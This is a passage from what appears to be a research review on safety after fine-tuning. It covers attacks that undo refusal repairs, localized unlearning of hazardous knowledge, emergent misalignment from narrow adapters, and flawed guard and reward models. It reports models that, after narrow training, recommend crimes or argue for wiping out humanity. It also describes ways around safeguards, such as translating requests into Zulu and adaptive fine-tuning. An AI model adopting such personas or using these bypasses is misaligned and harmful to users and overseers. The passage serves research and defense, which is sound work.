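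None of the three repairs has fully passed the first check. Hsu and colleagues warn that attackers might adapt to Safe LoRA. A similar projection restored Llama's refusal rate to at least 92 percent after two attacks designed to defeat the removal of the strongest directions, but neither attack targeted the projection. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write harmful requests that the router would misclassify as harmless, but they did not test this. Chhabra and colleagues optimized GCG's strings against the repaired models, so that attack took the edit into account. However, they did not fine-tune those models again, and they expect sufficiently adaptive attacks could get around the edit.

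The two-layer adapter was tested on the widest range of fine-tuning data, with mixtures from 0 to 100 percent harmful. The weight edit was tested on five models, all fine-tuned only on harmless data. The freezing experiments used at most 100 harmful examples, which were enough to defeat the defense.

The third check, on refusals of harmless requests, is needed because a restored refusal rate can be misleading by itself. When Lee and colleagues added the refusal direction back to Qwen, refusal returned to 98 percent, but the model also refused 66 percent of harmless requests. The two 2026 repairs caused few such errors, but they were tested on easy material. Zhang and colleagues measured no false refusals on news articles, and Chhabra and colleagues found an increase of at most 1.3 points on everyday instructions. Harmless questions that sound dangerous would be a harder test for both repairs.

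Comparisons with controls weaken the case for some of the chosen locations. As a control for projection, Lee and colleagues shrank each update to the size that projection would leave, without changing its direction. After ordinary attacks, projection restored refusal much better than shrinking did (80 to 96 percent, compared with 28 to 78 percent). After the two attacks designed against the other repair, shrinking did just as well. The direction of the projection therefore helps in some cases, but in others the benefit comes simply from discarding at least 83 percent of the update.

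Zhang and colleagues compared the two-layer adapter with one trained on the other layers. On Mistral 7B, 49.4 percent of answers were unsafe without any repair, 0.2 percent with the adapter on the other layers, and 0.1 percent with it on the chosen layers. On Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 3.2, 0.9 and 0.2 percent. Most of the improvement evidently comes from the new safety training, and the choice of layers adds little.

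Finally, Lee and colleagues tried to predict from the update alone whether removing its two strongest directions would repair the model. They measured how evenly the update's strength was spread across its directions and set an alarm threshold using 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama. Of the 14 cases in which the repair failed, the alarm caught all three deliberately spread attacks but missed the other 11. Ten of those 11 were ordinary attacks whose updates looked no different from harmless ones.

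Freezing has a similar problem, since a provider can't tell whether it will work without knowing roughly how many harmful examples the data contains. The router gives a separate warning for each request, but it may not detect unfamiliar forms of harm. When Zhang and colleagues translated harmful requests into Zulu, 61.5 percent of the repaired model's answers were unsafe. The figure for the original Llama was 66.8 percent, so the weakness existed before fine-tuning.

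## Removing knowledge by training only the layers that look it up

Freezing particular layers did little to protect refusal from a direct attack. The choice of layers may matter more for unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge, though early evidence was discouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that people can change a fact in a model by editing weights far from where the usual methods locate it. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues argued that the usual methods locate the wrong thing, and reported that unlearning holds up better when training changes only the layers that look a fact up.

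### Lookup and readout

Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "LeBron James plays the sport of". Earlier studies of factual recall suggest that it does so in two stages. In the lookup stage, MLP modules in the early layers add facts about the person, including his sport, to the residual stream while the model processes the name. In the readout stage, later attention heads carry the sport to the last position, where later modules turn it into the word "basketball".

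If training changes only the readout, the model stops giving the answer, but its early layers still write the sport into the residual stream. A question in another format may still retrieve it, and a little retraining can restore the original readout. Changing the lookup instead should keep the sport out of the stream, whatever the format of the question.

Guo, Syed and colleagues located the layers that look up facts in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. Their main dataset covers 1,567 athletes who play baseball, basketball or football. They trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations after each layer. Accuracy rose steeply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma 7B and layers 2 to 8 of the other two models, so they chose to train the MLP modules in those layers. They left out the attention heads that also affected information about the sport.

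This approach does not work for CounterFact, a set of more varied facts with too many possible answers for such a classifier. For CounterFact, they worked backwards from the output using path patching, which changes what one component passes to another and leaves all other paths alone. They first found the components that directly raised the score of the correct answer relative to a wrong one. They then searched for the MLP modules that affected the score through those components, and treated these modules as the ones that look up the facts.

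### Why automated methods chose other layers

Causal tracing and attribution patching, two automated methods, rank components by their effect on the final answer. Guo, Syed and colleagues expected them to rank the readout above the lookup, because many facts share the readout, while the lookup is spread over several layers. In Gemma 7B, both methods scored later MLP modules highest. Attribution patching did the same in the other two models, but causal tracing also picked out some of the lookup modules, especially in Gemma 2 9B. In one comparison on CounterFact, attribution patching selected 60 percent of the MLP weights used for readout and 9 percent of those used for lookup. Causal tracing selected 30 percent of the readout weights and 36 percent of the lookup weights, so missing the lookup cannot be the only reason for its poor results below.

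Large gradients in a layer also don't guarantee that training it will work well for unlearning. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) found high gradients in the final layers, but unlearning worked poorly when it changed only the last two layers.

### Other question formats and side effects

Guo, Syed and colleagues fine-tuned only the selected components, and also trained on other facts and ordinary text to limit side effects. They compared the lookup layers with automatically selected components, random components, all the MLP modules and the whole model. The table gives accuracy in percent after training to forget which athletes play basketball. The multiple-choice questions offered four sports.

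| Weights trained | Basketball, original wording | Basketball, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

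With attribution patching, the model seemed to have forgotten everything when questioned in the original format, but it answered 77 percent of the questions correctly in a new format. Training the lookup layers gave the best result in the new format and the highest MMLU score.

Training the whole model came fairly close, though. Guessing among four sports would give 25 percent accuracy, so both models were avoiding the right answer, and the gap between 11 and 20 percent may not mean that one had lost more knowledge. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes a standard unlearning method that lowered accuracy in some layers to about 20 percent, where chance was 50. The paper counts this as a failure to erase the knowledge, because a model that reliably avoids an answer must still carry information about it.

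Training the lookup layers had a clearer advantage when Guo, Syed and colleagues taught models a new, false sport for 16 or 64 athletes. On multiple-choice questions, models trained at those layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models trained at any other location. On CounterFact, edits to the lookup layers also carried over best to multiple-choice questions and changed slightly fewer similar facts that should have stayed the same.

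### Relearning half of the facts

Guo, Syed and colleagues checked whether the original facts were still in the model by retraining it on the true sports of half the edited athletes and testing it on the other half. The model can't infer one athlete's sport from another's, so any recovery on the second half suggests that the knowledge had survived. The retraining used LoRA at rank 512 on all the linear modules.

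Models edited in layers chosen by causal tracing recovered as much as 63 percent of the held-out facts, compared with about 20 percent for models edited in the lookup layers. But the paper's appendix calls training the whole model, all the MLP modules or a random selection "competitive" with training the lookup layers. The experiment is therefore good evidence against choosing layers by causal tracing, but much weaker evidence for choosing the lookup layers over those other options. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7 percent, so that test showed little difference between the methods.

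Classifiers applied to the edited models gave similar results. They could still detect the original sport in the early layers almost every time after edits guided by the automated methods, and least often after lookup edits. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since changing a late layer cannot affect the activations before it. In Gemma 2 9B, training the whole model again did about as well as training the lookup layers.

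### Planting knowledge in known weights

Nobody knows exactly which weights hold a fact that a model learned in pretraining. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by planting facts about fictitious authors in a random tenth of the vectors that the MLP modules store. They then ran unlearning on either those vectors or a different random tenth.

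Knowing where the facts were stored did not help. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures of the balance between forgetting and retention, no difference came close to statistical significance (the smallest p-value was 0.31). Other vectors could evidently compensate for those that held the facts. However, Lee, Hwang and colleagues did not retrain the models afterwards, which might have revealed a difference. In the basketball experiment, several locations also looked equally good until the question format changed.

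*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) did include further training. The researchers planted the personal details of invented people in randomly scattered weights of models with 1 and 7 billion weights. They scored each unlearning method by estimating how often a weight that held the data stood out more in the resulting changes than one that did not, where 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a method given the true location scored 0.915.

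They then trained the models to answer questions about other people and asked for the forgotten details up to 200 times. The method that trained only the true location leaked the fewest email addresses. For phone numbers and driver's licenses, it leaked no less than SimNPO, an existing method that may change any weight. The two methods used different training objectives, so location may not explain the whole advantage on email addresses.

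The two experiments suggest that changes in many parts of a model can stop it from giving an answer, but that they may last longer when made where the knowledge is stored. Both experiments used artificially planted knowledge, and what a model learns in pretraining may be spread more widely through the model.

### Unlearning dangerous knowledge

In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) applied localized unlearning to WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. To find the modules that mattered, they copied activations from hazardous questions to matched harmless ones and vice versa. They then changed only selected weights in those modules and avoided directions important for general ability.

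On Qwen3-8B, this edit lowered average accuracy from 62.1 to 38.9 percent and preserved 95.8 percent of the model's performance on general tests. Gradient ascent, which trains the whole model to make the original answers less likely, lowered accuracy to a similar 39.8 percent but preserved only 87.4 percent of general performance. Expanding the edit from 1 to 5 percent of the weights lowered WMDP accuracy by only another 2.4 points and reduced general performance by more than 4 points.

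Das and Roy retrained models that all started at about 40 percent on WMDP, and every one regained much of the knowledge. The localized version generally regained it more slowly, so they describe recovery as delayed rather than prevented. Their method restricts both the location and the direction of the change, so the comparison does not show how much the location contributed. Direction can matter by itself, since *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports that also changing the minor directions of the model's internal values reduced recovery on three sets of knowledge with little effect on general ability.

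Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, updated layers where the gradients were large for the facts to forget and small for those to keep. On invented facts, this worked better than updating only the early layers. They tested jailbreak prompts and reduced numerical precision, but not relearning. In a Llama model with 1 billion weights, unlearning lowered measured memorization from 5.80 to 1.24 on a ten-point scale, but storing the weights at 4 bits each raised it to 2.44.

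### Components that move during training

All these methods choose a location before training starts. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that this choice can become outdated as the model learns. Using 15 tasks with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they repeatedly searched for each task's circuit, a small set of components and connections that reproduces the model's behavior on the task.

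They measure movement by circuit distance. They intervene on each connection, record how much the output changes, and repeat this after training. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences. If two connections have effects of 5 and 1 before training and 2 and 4 afterwards, the distance is 3 + 3 = 6, before scaling. Circuit stability measures how settled the mechanism is. They draw two random fifths of the task's examples, rank the connections by their effect in each, and correlate the rankings. A value near 1 means the model relies on the same connections for both samples.

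The table shows results for Mistral 7B on two skills (continuing a repeated pattern and reversing a list) and two sets of facts. Distances are in units of 0.00001.

| Task | Attention distance | MLP distance | Attention stability | MLP stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pattern | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Facts (FEVER) | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
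| Facts (zsRE) | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Attention components usually moved two to three times as far as MLP components, but on a task about choosing "he" or "she", the MLP components moved slightly further. Circuits moved even when the model already answered every training example correctly. The published formula adds up changes without dividing by the number of connections, which could inflate the figure for attention if its many heads count separately. The stability scores do not have this problem, and they also show the MLP modules to be more stable.

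Chen and colleagues then trained only 800 of Mistral's components on arithmetic. Choosing the components from the circuit found before training worked better than training the whole model, but no better than choosing 800 at random. Accuracy improved when they used the circuit found after an ordinary training run. This supports their explanation that the earlier circuit was out of date, although a developer would have to train the model once to find the later one.

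They conclude that localization seems effective mainly because researchers test it on factual knowledge, which depends on MLP circuits that change slowly. Their unlearning results only modestly support this. Accuracy on the biology part of WMDP after unlearning was 26.4 percent with located components and 28.4 percent with random ones. For the repeated-pattern skill, the figures were 4.5 and 4.8 percent.

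Chen and colleagues also identified their circuits by effects on the output, the criterion that Guo, Syed and colleagues blame for the failures of automated methods. The arithmetic result therefore does not show that a search for lookup layers would fail. Chen and colleagues did not test relearning. If MLP circuits do move slowly during training, that would help explain why lookup layers identified beforehand remain a useful target.

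### What carries over to refusal

By analogy with facts, refusal training changes something closer to the readout than the lookup, since the early layers can still look up what a harmful answer needs. Guo, Syed and colleagues cite a similar finding on toxic language, where a model trained to avoid it kept its internal representations of toxicity but no longer activated them. Their results are therefore a reason to remove dangerous knowledge as well as train refusal, but they do not identify a better layer in which to train refusal.

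Refusal also differs from a list of separate facts because the same response covers many requests. One of the sports experiments resembles refusal more closely. Guo, Syed and colleagues edited models to change the sport of every player of one sport to golf, then retrained them on the true sport of half the players. Accuracy on the other half returned to 100 percent regardless of where in the model they had made the edit. They excluded this result from their comparison because a model can infer the other half from the pattern. The same kind of inference probably helps harmful fine-tuning, since a model that learns to comply with some harmful requests starts to comply with others.

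Chen and colleagues did not test refusal, so it is unclear whether its components would move like those of a skill or stay in place like those of a fact. Weight transplants suggest that MLP modules carry most of the refusal behavior, but this does not mean that refusal is stored knowledge.

If unlearning succeeded, an attacker would have to supply the missing material. Current methods don't achieve this, because retraining on part of the material can bring back some of the rest. Leaving the material out of pretraining avoids having to find and erase it later.

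## Narrow training that spreads: emergent misalignment from small adapters

Fine-tuning a model on some harmful requests can teach it to comply with others, and sometimes the effects spread much further. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad answers in one domain starts to behave badly in unrelated ones. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, use the term only if fine-tuning caused the change, both the question and the bad content lie outside the training domain, and the model has not merely become less capable. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice would qualify if it began recommending crimes in response to non-medical questions, but not if it only gave more bad medical advice.

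### The first finding

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the flaws. On questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money or argued for wiping out humanity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The model had apparently learned from both the code and what the flaws implied about the code's author.

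Most later studies reuse the eight questions and the scoring. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes garbled text. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models and 13 training datasets for eight kinds of bad behavior, and found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could misbehave in very different ways.

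### One rank-one adapter

Models trained on insecure code often answer ordinary questions incoherently or with more code, which makes them awkward to study. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, takes its title from the term for models that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it. They instead trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports. This produced emergent misalignment in models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, using low-rank adapters at the larger sizes and full fine-tuning in models of up to 14 billion weights. They also produced it with just one rank-one adapter.

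Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe the rank-one setup, which they reused on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It has one adapter, where the usual setup puts one on every attention and MLP matrix, and it sets the constant α to 256. For an input $x$, the adapter adds

$$\alpha\,(a^{\top}x)\,b$$

to the output of its matrix. The large α lets the single direction $b$ have a strong effect.

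This direction is available on every prompt. Suppose that $a^{\top}x$ is 2 for a question about investments and 1.8 for a question about boredom. Training on financial advice then changes both answers by nearly the same amount. To confine the change to finance, training would have to produce an $a$ that responds to financial questions and hardly at all to others. Gröger and colleagues found that a constant shift keeps most of the gain from LoRA, which suggests that training often doesn't produce such an $a$.

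Availability explains how a narrow update can have broad effects, but not why the model learns something as general as malice. Rank-one adapters also taught reasoning models to refuse harmful requests, with small side effects on their reasoning.

### Higher ranks and full fine-tuning

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on Betley and colleagues' insecure code at different adapter ranks. The table gives percentages from one run at each rank.

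| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 15.8 | 79 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 86 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 92 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 93 |

Misalignment fell as LoRA rank rose, and it was almost absent after full fine-tuning. Over four further runs of each method, 3.4 percent of answers were misaligned after rank-32 LoRA and 0.3 percent after full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned models still learned to write insecure code.

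Rank may not be the only cause. The rank-64 adapters also learned the task better, each reaching a lower training loss than every rank-one adapter. At a lower learning rate, the rank-one adapter learned nothing and caused no misalignment. The pattern was also missing in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights, where the misalignment rate stayed at or below about 2 percent at every rank.

The training data mattered more than the method. After training on bad medical advice, the 32B model gave misaligned answers 25.1 percent of the time with LoRA and 22.1 percent with full fine-tuning. After training on good medical advice, it gave them at most 1 percent of the time with either method. Low-rank training made wrong generalization more likely when the harm in the data was hidden, at least in this model, but made little difference when the harm was obvious.

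Training on insecure code also doesn't reliably cause emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models with rank-32 adapters, twice each. They had the models complete 240 neutral sentence openings and compared the results with those of models trained on secure code. Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion weights, were significantly more misaligned in both runs.

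When misalignment emerged, the models had already learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task by the last checkpoint before it appeared. In one run of the 671-billion-weight model, a developer could have stopped after 8 of 40 steps with 93.3 percent of the skill and no measurable misalignment. In the least favorable run, stopping before misalignment appeared would have kept only 75 percent of the skill.

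### A direction shared between fine-tunes

If narrow training strengthens something the model already contains, separately trained models should change in similar ways. To test this, Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted a misalignment direction from a rank-one fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They steered the original model by adding this direction to its activations as it ran. Erasing the direction suppressed misalignment in that fine-tune and in others trained on different data.

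Nadaf compared how fine-tuning had shifted three of Turner and colleagues' published models from the same original model. The shifts had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. Nadaf also looked for the structure in the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning. He ran the model on identical answers twice, first after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and then after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations between the two runs gave a small set of directions, which overlapped strongly across four subject areas.

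Adding these directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time, while adding a random vector of the same size produced none. When Nadaf erased them throughout harmful fine-tuning, the rate fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while erasing random directions left it at 27.5 percent. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give. Erasing the directions may have left it unable to act as a reckless adviser at all, so the result does not show that one can stop the misalignment from spreading and keep the narrow behavior.

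Erasing the directions only after training was much less effective, removing about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf also tried three edits to the finished weights, and all failed. After one edit, adding the directions brought misalignment back at the same strength as in the unedited model.

Other researchers describe such directions as personas, or kinds of character that a model learned to portray from human writing. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, and found that a "toxic persona" feature controlled emergent misalignment most strongly. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature could make as many as 62 percent of answers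 misaligned. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Drake and Eberstadt's results suggest that the shared part is smaller than a similarity of 0.90 implies. They compared directions from four kinds of training data, correcting for activations varying much more along some directions than others. The correction lowered the similarity between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The closest pair, insecure code and medical advice, reached only 0.27, compared with at least 0.75 between repeated runs on the same code. The two studies measured different things, since Nadaf compared how whole models had shifted and Drake and Eberstadt compared the contrast between misaligned and aligned answers. Separate fine-tunes probably share part of a structure rather than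 all relying on a single mechanism.

Blocking a direction can also backfire. When Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen2.5-32B away from its misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the misalignment rate rose from 19 to 28 percent. They think training compensated by pushing harder toward misalignment. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a penalty at layer 20 was meant to prevent misalignment, but about 32 percent of answers were misaligned after two passes over financial data. Copying in the original model's values before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than copying them in at or after that layer. Like the freezing experiments on refusal, this shows that training can get around a restriction on one part of the network.

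### Why the general solution comes first

A model trained on bad financial advice could fit the data by learning to be reckless only about money, or by learning the simpler rule of being reckless about everything. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two solutions and found the general one much easier to reach, because it was more efficient and more stable.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. They were looking for a narrower solution, meaning a run that fit the data at least as well as another run but stayed better aligned on other subjects. They found no convincing case, and the apparent differences shrank as they asked more questions. They varied only the schedule, so changing the data or the objective might still produce a narrower solution.

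Drake and Eberstadt tested whether moving toward the misalignment direction helps a model fit its training data. In the 32B model, a small step in that direction lowered the loss on insecure code at a rate of 0.52, while a step in a random direction made almost no difference. But the rate for secure code was 0.37, so much of the benefit was unrelated to misalignment. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, moving in the misalignment direction no longer affected the loss, which fits their view that a model with enough freedom to change learns a separate solution for the task. A narrow solution therefore exists for code, but low-rank training tends not to find it.

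Changing what the examples imply can remove the advantage of the general solution. Drake and Eberstadt used a method called inoculation, adding text to the training prompts that presented the insecure code as a legitimate, requested security exercise. With rank-32 LoRA, the misalignment rate fell from about 5 percent to zero in three runs.

Nadaf's results with the course-material version of the code were less clear. The first training step on ordinary insecure code pushed the model toward misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the course version. The difference was about 7 percent of the push they shared, and a first step on harmless chat pushed harder than either. After training, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time with the ordinary version and 4.5 to 8.0 percent with the course version. Betley and colleagues had found the reverse in GPT-4o.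 The implied intent of the data may matter less in a 14-billion-weight model, or the effect of insecure code there may be too weak to measure reliably.

### Three recurring attention heads

Similar directions could still come from different parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three rank-32 adapters on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using the medical, financial and sports datasets. They computed a misalignment direction at layer 23 for each adapter, then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far each copied output moved the activations along that direction.

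All three adapters shared three of their five most important heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18. If each search had picked five of the 368 eligible heads at random, the chance of all three lists sharing even one head would have been less than 1 in 1,000. Some of the overlap may come from the method, because Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written.

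To test whether the heads affect behavior, they had each model write its answers with the outputs of its top five heads replaced by those of the original model's heads. As a control, they did the same with random heads from the same layers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Heads replaced | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Top five | 22.9 | 12.5 | 11.1 |
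| Five random heads (average) | 33.5 | 55.3 | 42.6 |

The top five heads mattered far more than random heads, and coherence did not drop. The heads were also partly interchangeable between fine-tuned models. When Haseeb and Tahir copied the output of the three shared heads from one model into another, they restored 59 to 119 percent of those heads' original effect on which answers the model preferred.

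This is stronger evidence of a common location than the searches for refusal weights produced, but it comes from one small model and nine test questions. The search also left out the MLP modules, which the adapters had changed too, and some misalignment remained in every model. All three adapters started from the same weights, so the agreement doesn't show where a different model would develop the behavior.

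### What Rao and colleagues could not reproduce

Rao and colleagues tested how robust emergent misalignment is by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again, and also in the opposite order. They used both a single rank-one adapter and rank-32 adapters on all the usual modules, and asked the model the eight standard questions at regular intervals.

Misalignment itself replicated with both setups. The experiments showed no strong effect on responses to the harmful requests in StrongREJECT. Emergent misalignment mainly changes how a model answers harmless questions, so it differs from a loss of refusal.

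They did not reproduce the phase transition that Turner and colleagues had reported, in which the adapter's direction turned sharply during training as misalignment set in. To detect such a turn, they compared the adapter's weights at each step with its weights five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine similarity of the two differences is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and 1 if they reverse direction. With the rank-one adapter, the similarity spiked at about step 200 of the first phase, but the spike didn't coincide with the rise in misalignment. Later phases had many peaks, whether the model was getting better or worse.

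This part of the challenge is weaker than it looks, because Rao and colleagues compared the rank-one adapter's spike with misalignment scores from the rank-32 run. Still, a sharp turn is a poor warning sign of misalignment, because irregular peaks appear in later phases.

Their most useful result is that answer length explained much of how quickly a misaligned model seemed to recover, and why it then seemed immune to more bad advice. In the first experiments, training on 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model almost at once, and it stayed aligned when they retrained it on bad advice. They later noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, retraining on bad advice made the model misaligned again.

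### Retraining on good answers

Wang and colleagues had also found that a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested which examples work in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization) and wrote good and bad answers for all 12 combinations. They trained a separate LoRA model on the bad answers from each combination, then retrained each model on good answers from every combination in turn.

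In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, good answers from almost any combination of subject and task brought misalignment close to zero on 240 questions covering 29 subjects, even when they didn't match the subject or task of the bad answers. Misalignment had spread less evenly, carrying over easily to new subjects but less well to new tasks. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a bad medical summary.

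Askin and colleagues suggest that recovery is easier because the original models had already received extensive safety training. If so, the bad training suppressed the earlier behavior without erasing it. The same seems to have happened to refusal after harmless fine-tuning, since a little safety data brought it back. Retraining could likewise suppress the misalignment without erasing it. Domingues and colleagues point to mitigations that produce models which pass standard tests but misbehave when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Some misalignment may therefore survive even if a model rarely misbehaves on ordinary questions.

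### The effect of pretraining data

Pretraining a large model many times would cost too much, so Askin and colleagues studied the effect of pretraining in a small model trained on an artificial language. Each task in this language has two valid answers, and they labeled one aligned and the other misaligned. They varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining, trained the model to give aligned answers everywhere, and then trained it to give misaligned answers for one combination of subject and task.

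For the easiest task, the share of misaligned answers in the pretraining data made little difference. Misaligned answers in other subjects increased by 15 to 18 percentage points whether that share was 32.5 or 100 percent. For the hardest task, the increase roughly doubled over the same range, from about 7 to 15 points. It also grew from 20 to 37 percent of the increase in the subject used for training, so the misalignment became more widespread as well as stronger.

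Earlier exposure to bad answers can therefore make the effects of later narrow training spread further, at least on tasks the model has not learned well. But the "misaligned" answers in this language were arbitrary alternatives with no harmful meaning, so the experiment gives only indirect support for efforts to align models during pretraining.

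## Models trained to judge: safety classifiers, guard models and reward models

Developers also fine-tune models to evaluate text. A safety classifier labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. A guard model is a safety classifier that screens another model's inputs or outputs. A reward model scores answers, and reinforcement learning then trains a chat model to write answers with higher scores. A judge model can also compare two answers or grade their quality.

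When a model trained to judge generalizes wrongly, the failure is harder to notice than when a chat model stops refusing harmful requests. Anyone can read the harmful text the chat model produces. A failing classifier still outputs "safe" or "unsafe", so someone has to check its labels against other evidence to find the errors. A failing reward model can make training look successful, because its scores keep rising while the true quality of the answers falls. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) describe this as over-optimization in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*.

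An evaluator's errors can also look like a change in the model under test. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a small multilingual chat model on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. The guard model Qwen3Guard flagged 5.2 percent of its Korean answers to harmful prompts before the training and 17.9 percent afterwards. Three native Korean speakers, who did not know which model had written which answer, also found a rise, but only about 40 to 75 percent as large. One author, reading under the same conditions, found no statistically reliable rise. The guard also flagged 5.5 points more of the Korean answers to harmless prompts after the training, so it was probably reacting partly to a change in style. Comparing a guard's scores before and after fine-tuning therefore does not cancel out its errors.

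### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same classifier

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison of training methods for such models in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. They trained two models, each with about 400 million parameters and pretrained on the same data, to label prompts as safe or unsafe. One was an encoder, where every token can draw on the whole prompt, and the other was a decoder, where each token can draw only on earlier tokens, as in a chat model. The LoRA runs used rank 16 on every attention and MLP matrix and trained about one-fiftieth as many parameters as full fine-tuning.

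The models output their verdicts in three formats. Some had a classification head, a small new layer that turns the model's last vectors into two scores. Others wrote the word "safe" or "unsafe", and a third group wrote the word followed by a one-sentence reason. Each combination had 15 training runs, except those with reasons, which had nine.

The table gives average accuracy in percent, with safe and unsafe prompts weighted equally, so guessing would score 50. The training data came from Aegis 2.0. WildJailbreak contains jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them, and ToxicChat contains real user prompts. The last column gives the share of harmless prompts from OR-Bench that sound harmful and that the model flagged as unsafe. The bottom row shows results for Ministral 3 8B, a larger chat model that the researchers prompted but did not train.

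| Model and output | Training | Aegis 2.0 | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, head | LoRA | 82.6 | 63.8 | 79.1 | 37.9 |
| Encoder, head | Full | 84.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 27.1 |
| Decoder, head | LoRA | 78.0 | 54.5 | 75.4 | 61.7 |
| Decoder, head | Full | 80.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 | 53.3 |
| Decoder, word | LoRA | 78.7 | 55.7 | 76.8 | 66.0 |
| Decoder, word | Full | 81.3 | 57.7 | 77.8 | 45.7 |
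| Decoder, word and reason | LoRA | 82.7 | 69.0 | 84.5 | 29.1 |
| Decoder, word and reason | Full | 82.6 | 68.7 | 86.3 | 34.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B, word | None | 76.8 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 2.6 |

On Aegis, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.1 to 2.8 points in the three pairs whose training didn't include a reason. These runs used learning rates taken from earlier research. Alderete and colleagues then tried six learning rates for each method on the encoder, and the best rate for each was a quarter of the original. When they repeated the comparison at those rates, LoRA scored 84.4 percent and full fine-tuning scored 84.1 percent.

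LoRA was also much more sensitive to a poorly chosen learning rate. At 20 times its best rate, its validation accuracy fell from 86.9 to 68.0 percent, while full fine-tuning fell only from 86.8 to 83.2 percent. LoRA's apparent disadvantage on the encoder therefore came from training at the wrong rate. The same may be true of the decoder, where the researchers did not search the rates for both methods. For the decoder version that writes only a word, halving LoRA's rate raised accuracy by 1.7 points, making up most of its 2.7-point deficit.

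### A reason written after the verdict

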